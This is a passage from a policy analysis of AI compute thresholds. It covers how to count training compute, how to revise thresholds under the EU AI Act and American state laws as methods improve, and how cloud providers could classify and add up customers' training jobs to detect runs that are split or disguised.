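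On balance, the Commission's scheme is the best starting point of the four. It covers the large items developers can measure, and it spares them from tracing public data or assigning a share of every failed experiment to a model. It would be stronger if it also counted resources the developer itself had recently published, covered student models whose teachers exceed the threshold, and added up modifications by different companies.

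That last change would require each company in a series to know how much compute had already been used on the model. According to the European Commission, the technical file that providers keep for the authorities must describe the computational resources used in training. The separate documentation for companies that build on the model covers its intended tasks, technical specifications and training data, but the Commission's summary does not mention compute. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk may be exempt from both requirements. Other companies can modify these models most easily, so a running compute total is most likely to be missing where a series of modifications would begin. Requiring providers to publish the running total with each open model would fix this with very little effort.

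## Revising the threshold as methods improve

Even if all of a model's training compute is counted, the right threshold changes over time. Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so they need less compute each year to build a model with given abilities. If the compute required falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that first took C FLOP takes C / g^t after t years. At g = 3, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, two years later. A developer could then use a ninth of the compute that triggers the American laws to build the kind of model they were written for, without splitting the workload or hiding any compute.

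### How fast the requirement falls

The factor of 3 comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches a similar figure from the prices people pay to run models. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Among open models, and after adjusting for cheaper hardware, it fell by a factor of about 3 a year. This is indirect evidence, since a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.

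More recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year. The answer is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4 times a year and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress at all) to 50.

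The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The median slope is a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. The author expects a reduction of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

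| Fall in required compute per year | Where the rate comes from | Compute after two years, starting from 10^26 FLOP | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of the Epoch AI and MIRI intervals | 2.5 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 3× | *The Price of Progress* | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |
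| 20× | MIRI, expected rate | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The bottom rows are open to doubt for three reasons. Fitting lines through the models trained with the least compute leaves only a handful of points per line, and Epoch AI notes that the technique has occasionally produced absurd rates such as 30,000 times a year. Developers also tune models to benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Finally, some of the apparent reduction is compute that has moved elsewhere, such as into training a teacher model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The faster the requirement seems to be falling, the more a regulator should check how much of the fall comes from compute that its rule doesn't count.

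It is also unclear whether the compute needed for a fixed capability will keep falling at past rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older architecture. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16, so one invention produced larger savings as developers scaled up. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how analysts could mistake this for a steady stream of new inventions. If that is what happened, the requirement may fall more slowly from now on, because developers have already switched to the transformer. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates them to 10^23, which is a hundred thousand times more compute. Current thresholds are another hundred to a thousand times higher.

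A rate between 3 and 20 seems reasonable for planning, though that range is uncomfortably wide. Even at a rate of 3, a threshold that isn't revised would be nine times too high after two years. *The Closing Window* describes the limit of this process, in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and governing compute no longer works. A chip with a peak speed of 10^14 FLOP/s, running for a year at 40% utilisation, performs about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need only that much in about ten years at a rate of 3, or five years at a rate of 10. Scale-dependent methods would lengthen both periods, since they save less on small runs.

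### Holding capability constant or following the frontier

A regulator that wants to keep covering every model above a certain level of ability has to lower the threshold as methods improve. If it wants to cover only the newest and most advanced models, it has to raise the threshold instead, because developers keep training larger ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

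Regulators cannot use a single threshold for long to both hold capability constant and follow the frontier. Suppose two regulators start at 10^26 FLOP. After two years, the one holding capability constant has lowered its threshold to 1.1 × 10^25, assuming a rate of 3, while the one following the frontier has raised its threshold to 2.5 × 10^27. The thresholds then differ by a factor of 225, and the gap grows 15-fold each year. With the rate of 6 from Ho and colleagues, they would differ by a factor of 900 after two years.

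A threshold lowered over time to hold capability constant would soon cover a great many ordinary models. The EU threshold dates from 2023, and if methods improved threefold each year, three years of progress would bring it down to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. More than 200 models had passed 10^23 FLOP when *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* appeared, up from two in 2017. Most capabilities of 2023 frontier models have also turned out to be tolerable. Erben and colleagues add that a capability can become less risky as society adapts, for instance because other AI models help defend against misuse.

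A threshold that follows the frontier has the opposite problem, because it soon stops covering today's best capabilities. The largest training run grows fivefold each year, and a threshold set at a tenth of that run grows with it. Meanwhile, the compute needed for today's best capabilities shrinks. If it shrinks threefold each year, those capabilities drop below the threshold after about ten months, and if it shrinks tenfold, after about seven. Developers can then reproduce them without any duties. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that a head start can still be useful, because it gives people time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before they spread. However, a few months may not be enough to prepare defences against some capabilities, such as help with building a biological weapon.

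Erben and colleagues favour thresholds that follow the frontier, partly because they judged that training compute was growing faster than methods were improving. They name faster improvement in methods as one of two ways their approach could fail, since it would push thresholds down and force regulators to add conditions, such as a cutoff date, to avoid covering old models. When they wrote, compute was estimated to grow roughly 4 or 5 times a year and methods to improve 3 times. Epoch AI's best guess for methods is now 10 times a year and MIRI's estimate is 20, and either would put methods ahead. These estimates are noisy, so I would not call the case settled, but they weaken the argument for raising thresholds automatically.

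The size of the largest run is also an unreliable reference point. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on further training of a smaller model. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But that money also pays for experiments and for answering users, so these figures don't show how fast individual training runs are growing.

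### How many models the thresholds cover

At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 known models above 10^25 FLOP and none above 10^26. Later counts are poor. *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports that more than 30 models had passed 10^25 by May 2026, but the number is second-hand and the publisher, Tech Jacks Solutions, labels the evidence weak. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the coming months.

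The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest runs have "likely" exceeded 10^26. There seems to be no reliable public count of how many have. Many developers don't disclose their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it, and an estimate off by a factor of two can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. A regulator that receives notifications should know more than the public, but only about the developers that notify it.

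### The proposal to raise the EU threshold

Erben and colleagues advise raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, with the aim of covering the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their main reason is that the regulator has limited capacity: assessments require experts, who are scarce, and they feared that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 by 2026. They also argue that the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that it could burden smaller developers and discourage companies from entering the European market. The Commission can still individually designate a dangerous model that falls below the higher threshold.

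Their forecast was extremely uncertain. Across the three dates they considered, from August 2025 to August 2026, the interval ran from 25 to 2,007 models. The count reported in May 2026 is near the bottom of that range, so the large increase they worried about had not visibly happened. Their proposed threshold of 10^26 also fits awkwardly with their target of covering 10 to 20 models. At the end of 2024, it would have covered none, while the existing threshold already covered about the top 20. At 4 to 5 times growth a year, training compute takes about a year and a half to increase tenfold. The case for 10^26 was therefore stronger in late 2026 than when they made it, but if the aim is to cover 10 to 20 models and the true count is a little over 30, a smaller increase in the threshold might be enough.

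Raising the threshold also gives developers more room to stay below it. A developer could put ten times as much compute into a model before any duty applied, and as methods improved, the same compute would produce a more capable model each year. Individual designation would not make up for this, since the Commission has to notice the model first. A regulator's capacity is limited, but it can manage by examining some notified models lightly.

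### Ways to revise the number

One advantage of a fixed threshold is that everyone knows it, so developers can plan a year ahead and courts don't have to ask which version applied. The disadvantage is that the law's coverage changes as methods improve, without anybody deciding that it should.

Scheduled reviews let a regulator consider new evidence and consult developers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey of US agencies, all of which said that periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time. Agencies were also more likely to carry out reviews when the law gave them a clear interval. But developers can anticipate these reviews, and may time projects around them or disclose information selectively to influence the result. The threshold also has to remain effective until the next review, so with a six-month cycle Erben and colleagues would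 set it high enough to allow for a doubling of frontier compute.

A regulator could instead set the threshold at a fraction of the largest known training run, such as a tenth. The threshold would then change without a new decision each time, but a developer's duties would depend on what its competitors did. A large company could raise the threshold for everyone by announcing an enormous run. Developers would also have trouble planning, since a project might start above the threshold and finish below it, or the reverse if a reported run turned out to be smaller than claimed. The formula also does not account for better methods, so it suits only a regulator that has decided to keep the threshold in step with the largest runs.

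In their main text, Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent expert body that can revise the threshold whenever the evidence warrants it, while their summary recommends reviews twice a year with ongoing assessment in between. The two approaches can be combined. A standing body would build up expertise that a committee meeting twice a year would lack, and it could react to a sudden breakthrough. Developers would face more uncertainty, so Erben and colleagues propose a minimum period between changes, with an emergency procedure for exceptions. They also suggest publishing a non-binding range for future thresholds. Since large training runs typically take two to six months, a forecast covering the next year would tell most developers what thresholds to expect before they started.

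Another option is to define the threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods much as economists adjust prices for inflation. The law might refer to 10^25 FLOP at 2023 levels of efficiency. But there is no agreed index of efficiency. After three years, the threshold would be 3.7 × 10^23 actual FLOP if efficiency tripled each year, but 10^22 if it grew tenfold each year. Developers would have a strong incentive to dispute the conversion, and the lack of an agreed index would currently give them good grounds to do so.

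Regulators can avoid choosing a single purpose by setting several thresholds with different duties. A lower one could require a short notification, and a higher one could require evaluations and a safety plan. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2024 American proposal, would have required developers of smaller models to register and run benchmarks, and developers of larger models to get a permit. Thresholds can also vary by subject. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold, because such models can be dangerous at a much smaller size. Thresholds based on subject create disputes of their own, since it is hard to verify how much of a training set was biological.

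### Who can change the thresholds

The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which amends non-essential parts of an existing law. Under Article 51(3), as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds this way when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend that to six, so if the Commission reviewed the threshold twice a year, it could barely finish one change before starting the next.

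The Article gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as reasons to change the threshold, but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold that tracks capability, while better hardware leads to larger training runs, which are a reason to raise a threshold that tracks the frontier. The phrase "state of the art" supports tracking the frontier, as does the Act's concept of high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

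The Commission appears not to have used this power by late 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In April, according to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments were urging an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The amendments that took effect on July 27 mainly delayed duties for high-risk systems, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that they did not suspend the obligations for general-purpose models. In September, the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu still set the threshold at 10^25.

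The yearly review under California's SB 53 is weaker because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then enact. The first review is due by January 1, 2027, so a new threshold before then was always unlikely, and it is uncertain whether the department has settled on a recommendation. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency update the threshold directly. A change in California would also leave the thresholds in New York and Illinois as they are, so developers would lose the uniform threshold they now have across the three states.

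If Congress ever adopts a threshold, it could allow faster revisions by authorising an agency to issue an interim rule that takes effect at once and to collect comments afterwards. Executive Order 14110 likewise let the Secretary of Commerce update its threshold as needed.

### Whether a better number is enough

Some critics doubt that compute is worth measuring for this purpose. In 2024 Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly. She also argued that thresholds as governments had written them would probably fail to reduce risk. Small models were already outperforming much larger ones from a few years before.

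Later developments have supported much of this. In a joint article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning. That training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Together with more computing per answer, it raised the score on a test of difficult science questions from 48% to 77%. Spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. The article concludes that periodic updates to the threshold could account for better pre-training alone, but probably not for a training process in which the same compute adds much more at some stages than at others.

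Hooker's criticism is weaker against a threshold used only as a filter. Epoch AI expects new frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the developers that spend the most on compute, so a threshold can still identify models worth a first look if the regulator sets it low enough to allow for gains from later training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that current enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, and suggests a safety buffer for this reason. If the real concern began at 10^26, a tenfold buffer would put the threshold at 10^25.

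A lower threshold also makes splitting harder. A developer can keep a project of 2 × 10^26 FLOP within a 10^26 threshold by splitting it into two jobs. A threshold of 10^25 would require 20 jobs, and one of 10^24 would require 200. Each additional job creates more records and handovers, and involves more people who might notice that the jobs belong together. However, a 10^24 threshold would also cover a large amount of harmless work by companies with no frontier ambitions, and a regulator looking for a split project would have to search through all of it.

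Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends on the duties attached to it. A requirement to run expensive evaluations at 10^24 FLOP would be hard to justify, but a one-page notification would cost a developer very little compared with the training itself. For the EU, the most sensible arrangement would be to keep 10^25 FLOP as the notification threshold and move the heavier duties to a higher threshold that the Commission reviews on a published schedule. Developers would know the lower threshold years in advance, and if the higher one were set too high, the regulator would still have a list of the models it had missed. This would probably require new legislation, because Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the thresholds but not divide the duties between them.

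## Recognising training from the provider's side

Splitting a project into 20 or 200 jobs leaves more records to find, but compute providers hold those records alongside those of everything else their customers run. A provider has to know which jobs are training before it can add up the ones that may belong to a single training effort.

Aggregating a customer's compute depends on workload classification, which means judging from technical measurements whether a job is training, inference or something else. A provider that counted all chip time would constantly report large customers, whether or not they were training anything. For example, a company running 5,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation would pass 10^25 FLOP in 58 days just by answering users' questions. If the provider instead excluded whatever its customers called inference, it would miss any training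 job mislabelled as inference.

### What a provider can observe

Heim and colleagues argue that providers can use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to work out what type of job a customer is running and how much compute it uses. Customers have to say how many machines they want, with which chips and for how long, so that the provider can reserve them. Providers also measure energy use, the traffic between machines and the data entering and leaving the cluster to look after their equipment. Some record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Providers don't normally collect customers' code, training data or settings, because that would violate their privacy.

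Ansari (2026) surveys 20 monitoring and enforcement mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and rates this kind of record-keeping as deployable today, since providers already use the data for billing and fraud detection. But the records are incomplete, because each provider sees only its own machines and a developer that owns its data centre has no outside provider to monitor it.

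During training, computation and network traffic rise and fall in a regular cycle in these measurements, because the chips work through a batch of data, exchange their updates, and start again. Inference is less regular because users' requests arrive at uneven intervals and vary in length. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using records from a computing cluster at MIT. However, Seferis and Fist caution that the public datasets are not representative of frontier training.

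### A sorting rule based on size

Seferis and Fist propose a simple rule, their Algorithm 1, that doesn't need a trained classifier. The provider identifies the customer and asks what the job is for. If the customer declares that it is training, the provider labels it "training" and does no further tests. Otherwise, the provider compares three quantities with fixed cut-offs:

- the total number of operations
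- the number of operations per second
- the bandwidth between machines, meaning how much data they can exchange per second.

If all three measures reach their cut-offs, the provider labels the job "training", whatever the customer said. If only one or two do, the label is "potentially training", and someone should take a closer look. If none does, the label is "non-training", even if the job is a student training a small model. In practice, "non-training" means that the job is too small and slow to be a significant part of a frontier run.

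They suggest a cut-off of 10^24 total operations for a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The cut-off has to be much lower than the legal threshold because the provider may be looking at one piece of a larger project. If it were also 10^26, ten jobs of 10^25 FLOP could each be classed as "non-training" based on total compute. Algorithm 2, which adds up a customer's jobs, would then leave them out because it includes only jobs that Algorithm 1 has flagged. The European threshold is ten times lower, so a regulator there would need a cut-off of 10^23 for the same hundredfold margin.

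A low cut-off also catches a lot of ordinary work. The rule counts a job's theoretical operations, and at a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s each, 1,000 chips reach 10^23 FLOP in 28 hours and 10^24 in less than 12 days. The speed test is even stricter, because Seferis and Fist would set its cut-off so low that a developer staying under it would need three to four years to train a frontier model, by which time it would be out of date. Spreading 10^26 FLOP over three years gives about 10^18 FLOP/s, or roughly 1,000 of these chips. Any job on more chips than that would be at least "potentially training", however briefly it ran, and large inference services would trigger the rule constantly.

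The argument for accepting false alarms is that missing a training run is worse than making an unnecessary inspection, and that false alarms impose little burden because only a few providers and customers operate at the frontier. The second reason is more plausible for jobs on 50,000 chips than for jobs on 1,000, which far more companies can afford.

### Whether disguise can make a job look smaller

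Algorithm 1 only checks whether each quantity is large enough, so extra activity cannot bring a job back below a cut-off. Seferis and Fist therefore defend the algorithm by claiming that disguising a job can only add to its operations, speed and bandwidth.

The claim is strongest for total operations, because the developer has to do the arithmetic somewhere for a given model, dataset and training method. Developers can change speed and bandwidth more easily. A patient developer can use fewer chips for longer, so the speed cut-off depends on an assumption about how long developers will wait. Low-communication training reduces the traffic between groups of machines, although it changes the training method rather than disguising it. The rule flags a job if any one measurement is large, so a developer that reduces only the bandwidth still gets flagged on total operations. The rule is therefore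 quite robust for any single large job, but its breadth means it also flags most harmless large jobs.

The claim is also about what the chips do, not what the provider's records show. A cloud customer controls its own software but not the provider's measuring equipment. A developer with its own data centre controls both, so it could report false readings unless the chips produced tamper-proof reports.

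Some experimental evidence suggests that disguising training leaves additional traces. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) compared a desktop computer's power use at the wall with the power its graphics chip reported. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific jobs, but 180 to 230 watts under four of the disguises they tried. A provider measuring only the chip's power would have missed this increase.

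### Why counting operations is not enough

A count of operations shows how much computing a customer did but not what kind. In *Strategies and Detection Gaps in a Game-Theoretic Model of Compute Governance*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Moon and colleagues (2025) model the problem as a game in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. They find that duties based on FLOP alone may leave providers unable to detect training. Such a model can show where developers could exploit a rule, but not how often real providers would miss a training run.

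Ansari describes two of the study's suggestions for filling the gap. One is to measure what share of a chip's instructions are multiply-accumulate operations, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Neural networks consist largely of these operations, so a high share suggests AI work. The measure is less useful for separating training from inference, since both rely on these operations. The other is to use KYC checks, which can reveal a customer's intentions whether or not its jobs come near a compute threshold.

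Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work and calculated how many operations each performed per byte of data moved to or from memory. For 101 of them (35%), the ratio fell within the range typical of training. A provider that relied on this ratio alone would therefore mistake a good deal of ordinary inference for training. To tell them apart, it would need to watch how a job behaves over time.

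### A classifier trained on chip readings

The most detailed public test of this approach is also by Rahman and Tajdari. They used nine standard readings that Nvidia chips already provide, sampled once a second:

- how busy the processor and the memory are
- how much memory is in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- data sent and received over the chip's connection to the rest of the computer.

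Collecting these readings does not measurably slow the job. An earlier method based on detailed performance counters increased the running time by 1,200 to 5,300%, which no provider would accept for continuous monitoring.

The study recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. The study divided the records into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each window, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. The classifier is a random forest that combines the results of 400 decision trees. Each tree sorts windows through a series of yes-or-no tests on these statistics.

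The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. The paper presents these figures as results for undisguised jobs, but they cover 1,396 runs, so they must include most of the 421 runs in which training was deliberately disguised. A classifier given examples from all nine chip models made no mistakes on new undisguised jobs.

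Rahman and Tajdari attribute part of this success to training's higher energy use per token, since training on a token takes about three times as many operations as processing it in inference. But a provider usually can't see how many tokens a customer has processed, and inference on three times as many tokens would use about the same energy. The classifier therefore can't identify training from total energy use alone and also needs the pattern of energy use over time.

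The classifier's results on unfamiliar hardware depended on how varied its training examples were. When trained on eight chip models and tested on a ninth, it scored 100% for eight of the nine models tested this way and at least 99.4% for the B200. A classifier trained on only one data-centre chip consistently scored above 90% on other data-centre chips. One trained on only a consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, which is no better than chance. A regulator can avoid this problem by pooling data from several providers.

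The experiments used only Nvidia chips, so they don't directly show how well the classifier works on other hardware that matters for frontier training, such as Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and chips from AMD and Huawei. No run used more than eight chips, and the average run lasted less than three minutes. Large-scale training may well be easier to recognise, because thousands of chips have to work in step, but nobody has shown this with the classifier.

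### Results for disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds alternately disguising training jobs and retraining the classifier. They tried 20 families of disguise and tested each one against a classifier trained on the other 19, since a real provider would also face disguises it had not seen before.

| Test | Training correctly recognised |
|---|---|
| Disguises already in the classifier's examples | 100% |
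| New disguises, average over families designed without access to the classifier | 95.2% |
| New disguises, average including those designed with access to it | 92.2% |
| New disguises in the hardest round | 43–87% |
| New disguises on several chips at once | At least 99.6% |

Five of the 20 families had detection rates below 90%. In the hardest round, the evader could examine an earlier version of the classifier, which the paper calls a disaster scenario for governance. Providers therefore have reason to restrict access to the classifier and retrain it often. The multi-chip result is the most relevant to compute thresholds, since nobody trains a frontier model on one chip. It is encouraging, but it covers only four of the families and machines with at most eight chips.

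When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, nobody had systematically tested how well workload classification works when developers disguise their workloads. The experiments therefore give a first answer, but the same researchers designed both the disguises and the defence. They have published their code and invited others to defeat the classifier. Independent attempts would be more informative than further tests by the same team.

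### How many flags would be right

Even with an accuracy of 98.2%, most of the classifier's flags can be wrong if training is rare. If a provider runs 10,000 jobs and 1% of them, or 100, are training, the classifier would catch about 99 of these at the measured rates. It would also flag 3.06% of the other 9,900 jobs, or about 303. Only about a quarter of the 402 flags would be correct.

| Share of the 10,000 jobs that are training | Training jobs caught | Other jobs flagged | Flags that are right |
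|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |

In the experiments, 97% of the flags were correct because more than half of the data came from training. Disguise makes the results worse. If all 100 training jobs used the most effective disguise, the classifier would catch about 43 of them, and with the same 303 false alarms, one flag in eight would be correct.

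These calculations apply the error rates to whole jobs, but Rahman and Tajdari measured them on 30-second windows. A week-long job contains 20,160 such windows. If a provider flagged a job whenever a single window looked like training, it would flag almost every job. If it required most windows to look like training, and the errors were independent, false alarms would almost disappear. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because an inference job that resembles training in one minute probably resembles it in the next. The false-alarm rate for whole jobs could therefore be well above or below 3%, and a provider should measure it on its own customers' jobs before relying on the classifier.

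Combining the classifier with Algorithm 1 would make its flags much more accurate. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 jobs reach any of the size cut-offs, including all 100 training jobs. The classifier would still catch 99 of the training jobs but wrongly flag only about 12 of the other 400 jobs, so 89% of its flags would be right. The size tests make it hard for a large job to go unnoticed, and the classifier removes most of the inference jobs that they also catch. The classifier could also clear a well-disguised training job, but a provider could guard against this by requiring stronger evidence before clearing the very largest jobs.

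### Following up a flag

Training a model is legal, so a flag does not imply wrongdoing. A correctly flagged job only adds to the customer's running total. Most flagged customers will be far below any legal threshold, so a provider can add up the flagged jobs first and investigate only where the total comes close to one. Investigating all 402 flags, at two working days each, would take one expert about three and a half years.

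For the remaining cases, the provider can first check what it already knows. Its KYC records may show that the customer runs a popular chatbot, and the traffic in and out of the data centre may rise and fall with the working day. If the records don't explain the job, the provider can ask the customer to describe it briefly. The regulator would inspect only if the customer didn't answer or the answer didn't fit the measurements.

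Much of the appeal of classification is that it protects customers' privacy, but an inspector may have to read a customer's code and data to settle a doubtful case. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares this with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over inspections, which also created opportunities for spying. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. They failed to agree on a comprehensive ban and signed a treaty that left out underground tests. A domestic regulator has more authority over a company than one superpower had over another, but companies will still resist showing outsiders their training methods because of a false alarm.

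The number of inspections also depends on where the user sets the classifier's threshold, the estimated probability of training above which a job is flagged. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator would probably choose a low threshold, to miss as little training as possible, while a provider would choose a higher one to avoid bothering its customers. Since the provider also loses business when it questions customers, the regulator should set the threshold, or at least approve it.

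### Power meters for developers that own their data centres

A developer that runs its own data centre would be classifying its own jobs. Regulators could instead measure the site's power from outside. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for a cycle in the power supply that comes from training. Chips draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange updates, and each cycle takes about a second. Its length drifts as hardware slows down or warms up, so their method tracks a gradually changing cycle rather than a fixed one.

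In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations of inference. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. That false-alarm rate would still produce about three false alarms a day at each site, so the researchers also tested the method on a full day of readings. It caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective of eight disguises, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. If both rates held for the 10,000 jobs in the earlier example, there would be 87 correct flags and about 10 false ones. Reducing false alarms from 3% to 0.1% would therefore matter much more than losing 12 correct flags. In small experiments, the same disguise increased the compute needed for training by 93 to 267%, which would be a large added expense for a $100 million run.

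These figures come from a simulated data centre. Other work with a similar rhythm can also trigger the method. The meter measures a site or a rack, so it can't separate customers. In the simulations, the main job took 90% of the computing power, which resembles a company's own training site more than a cloud data centre with hundreds of tenants. For shared data centres, the provider's records remain the better source, and a meter would be most useful as an independent check on a developer that reports no training.

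## Adding up jobs across time, accounts and providers

Once a provider has flagged a job as possible training, it has to decide which other jobs to count with it. Seferis and Fist propose a procedure, Algorithm 2, that adds up a customer's flagged jobs in several ways, compares each sum with fixed limits, and labels the customer either "benign" or "to-be-inspected".

### The steps of Algorithm 2

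Three limits decide the result. C is a total number of operations, which Seferis and Fist take from the law, so it would be 10^26 FLOP in the American states. R is an average speed in FLOP/s. D is an amount of data, and simultaneous jobs that exchange more than D count as parts of one run. The provider then works through five steps:

1. Collect all the customer's jobs that Algorithm 1, the size-based sorting rule, flagged as possible training.
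2. Add up jobs that ran one after another, and divide the sum by the time they took to get their average speed.
3. Do the same for jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than D.
4. Do the same for combinations of successive and simultaneous jobs.
5. Mark the customer for inspection if any total reaches C or any average speed reaches R.

It repeats these steps for every interval between the start of the first job and the end of the last.

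Suppose a customer runs four jobs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP each, one after another. Each job is well below the 10^26 threshold, but together they total 1.2 × 10^26, and the running sum crosses the threshold a third of the way through the fourth job. Step 4 matters when a customer runs some jobs at the same time and others in succession. If two of the jobs run side by side in spring and the other two in autumn, any simultaneous or successive pair totals 6 × 10^25, and only the sum of all four exceeds the threshold.

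The provider adds up successive jobs run by the same customer even if it sees no technical link between them, because handing a partly trained model from one job to the next may involve only a single file transfer that nobody would notice. A company that trains four unrelated models therefore gets the same label as one that trains a single model in four stages.

Simultaneous jobs do need a link, so the result depends on D, which has a narrow usable range. Seferis and Fist would set D by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then lowering the product by a few orders of magnitude for safety. A model with 200 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 400 gigabytes. Training it on 10 trillion tokens, with an update every 10 million tokens, takes a million updates, so two copies would exchange about 400,000 terabytes. With a thousandfold margin, D would be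 400 terabytes. Low-communication training that cuts the traffic 500-fold would still move 800 terabytes, but that is only twice the limit. A ten-thousandfold margin would lower D to 40 terabytes, about the size of the training text itself, and a customer could then exceed the limit by copying a dataset from one job to another.

Read literally, the procedure also misses finished jobs, because its input lists only the customer's running and scheduled jobs. If a customer submitted each job after the previous one ended, the provider would never have two jobs to add up. The rest of the procedure makes sense only if the provider keeps records of finished jobs, and a rule based on the procedure should say how long to keep them.

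### The speed limit

R is the same speed cut-off Algorithm 1 uses. For 10^26 FLOP over three years, it comes to 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the peak speed of roughly 1,070 Nvidia H100 chips. Seferis and Fist assume a developer wants to train a frontier model within about 18 months, and note that 100 days is more typical. They therefore regard a delay of three years or more as "effectively safe".

With R this low, the limit on total compute hardly matters. Any group of jobs that reaches 10^26 FLOP in less than three years must have averaged more than 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so the speed test already catches it. If each of the four jobs in the example took 60 days, the first would run at 5.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than five times the speed limit, and the provider would mark the customer for inspection before there was a second job to add to the total. To stay under the speed limit, the customer would have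 to stretch each job to about 11 months.

Speed is worth measuring because, as Heim and colleagues point out, a customer that moves from one provider to the next may never reach the threshold for total compute at any of them, but each provider can see how fast the customer is using compute. A job running at 5.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s would reach 10^26 FLOP in 200 days, so a provider that hosts it for 60 days can ask what the customer plans to do afterwards.

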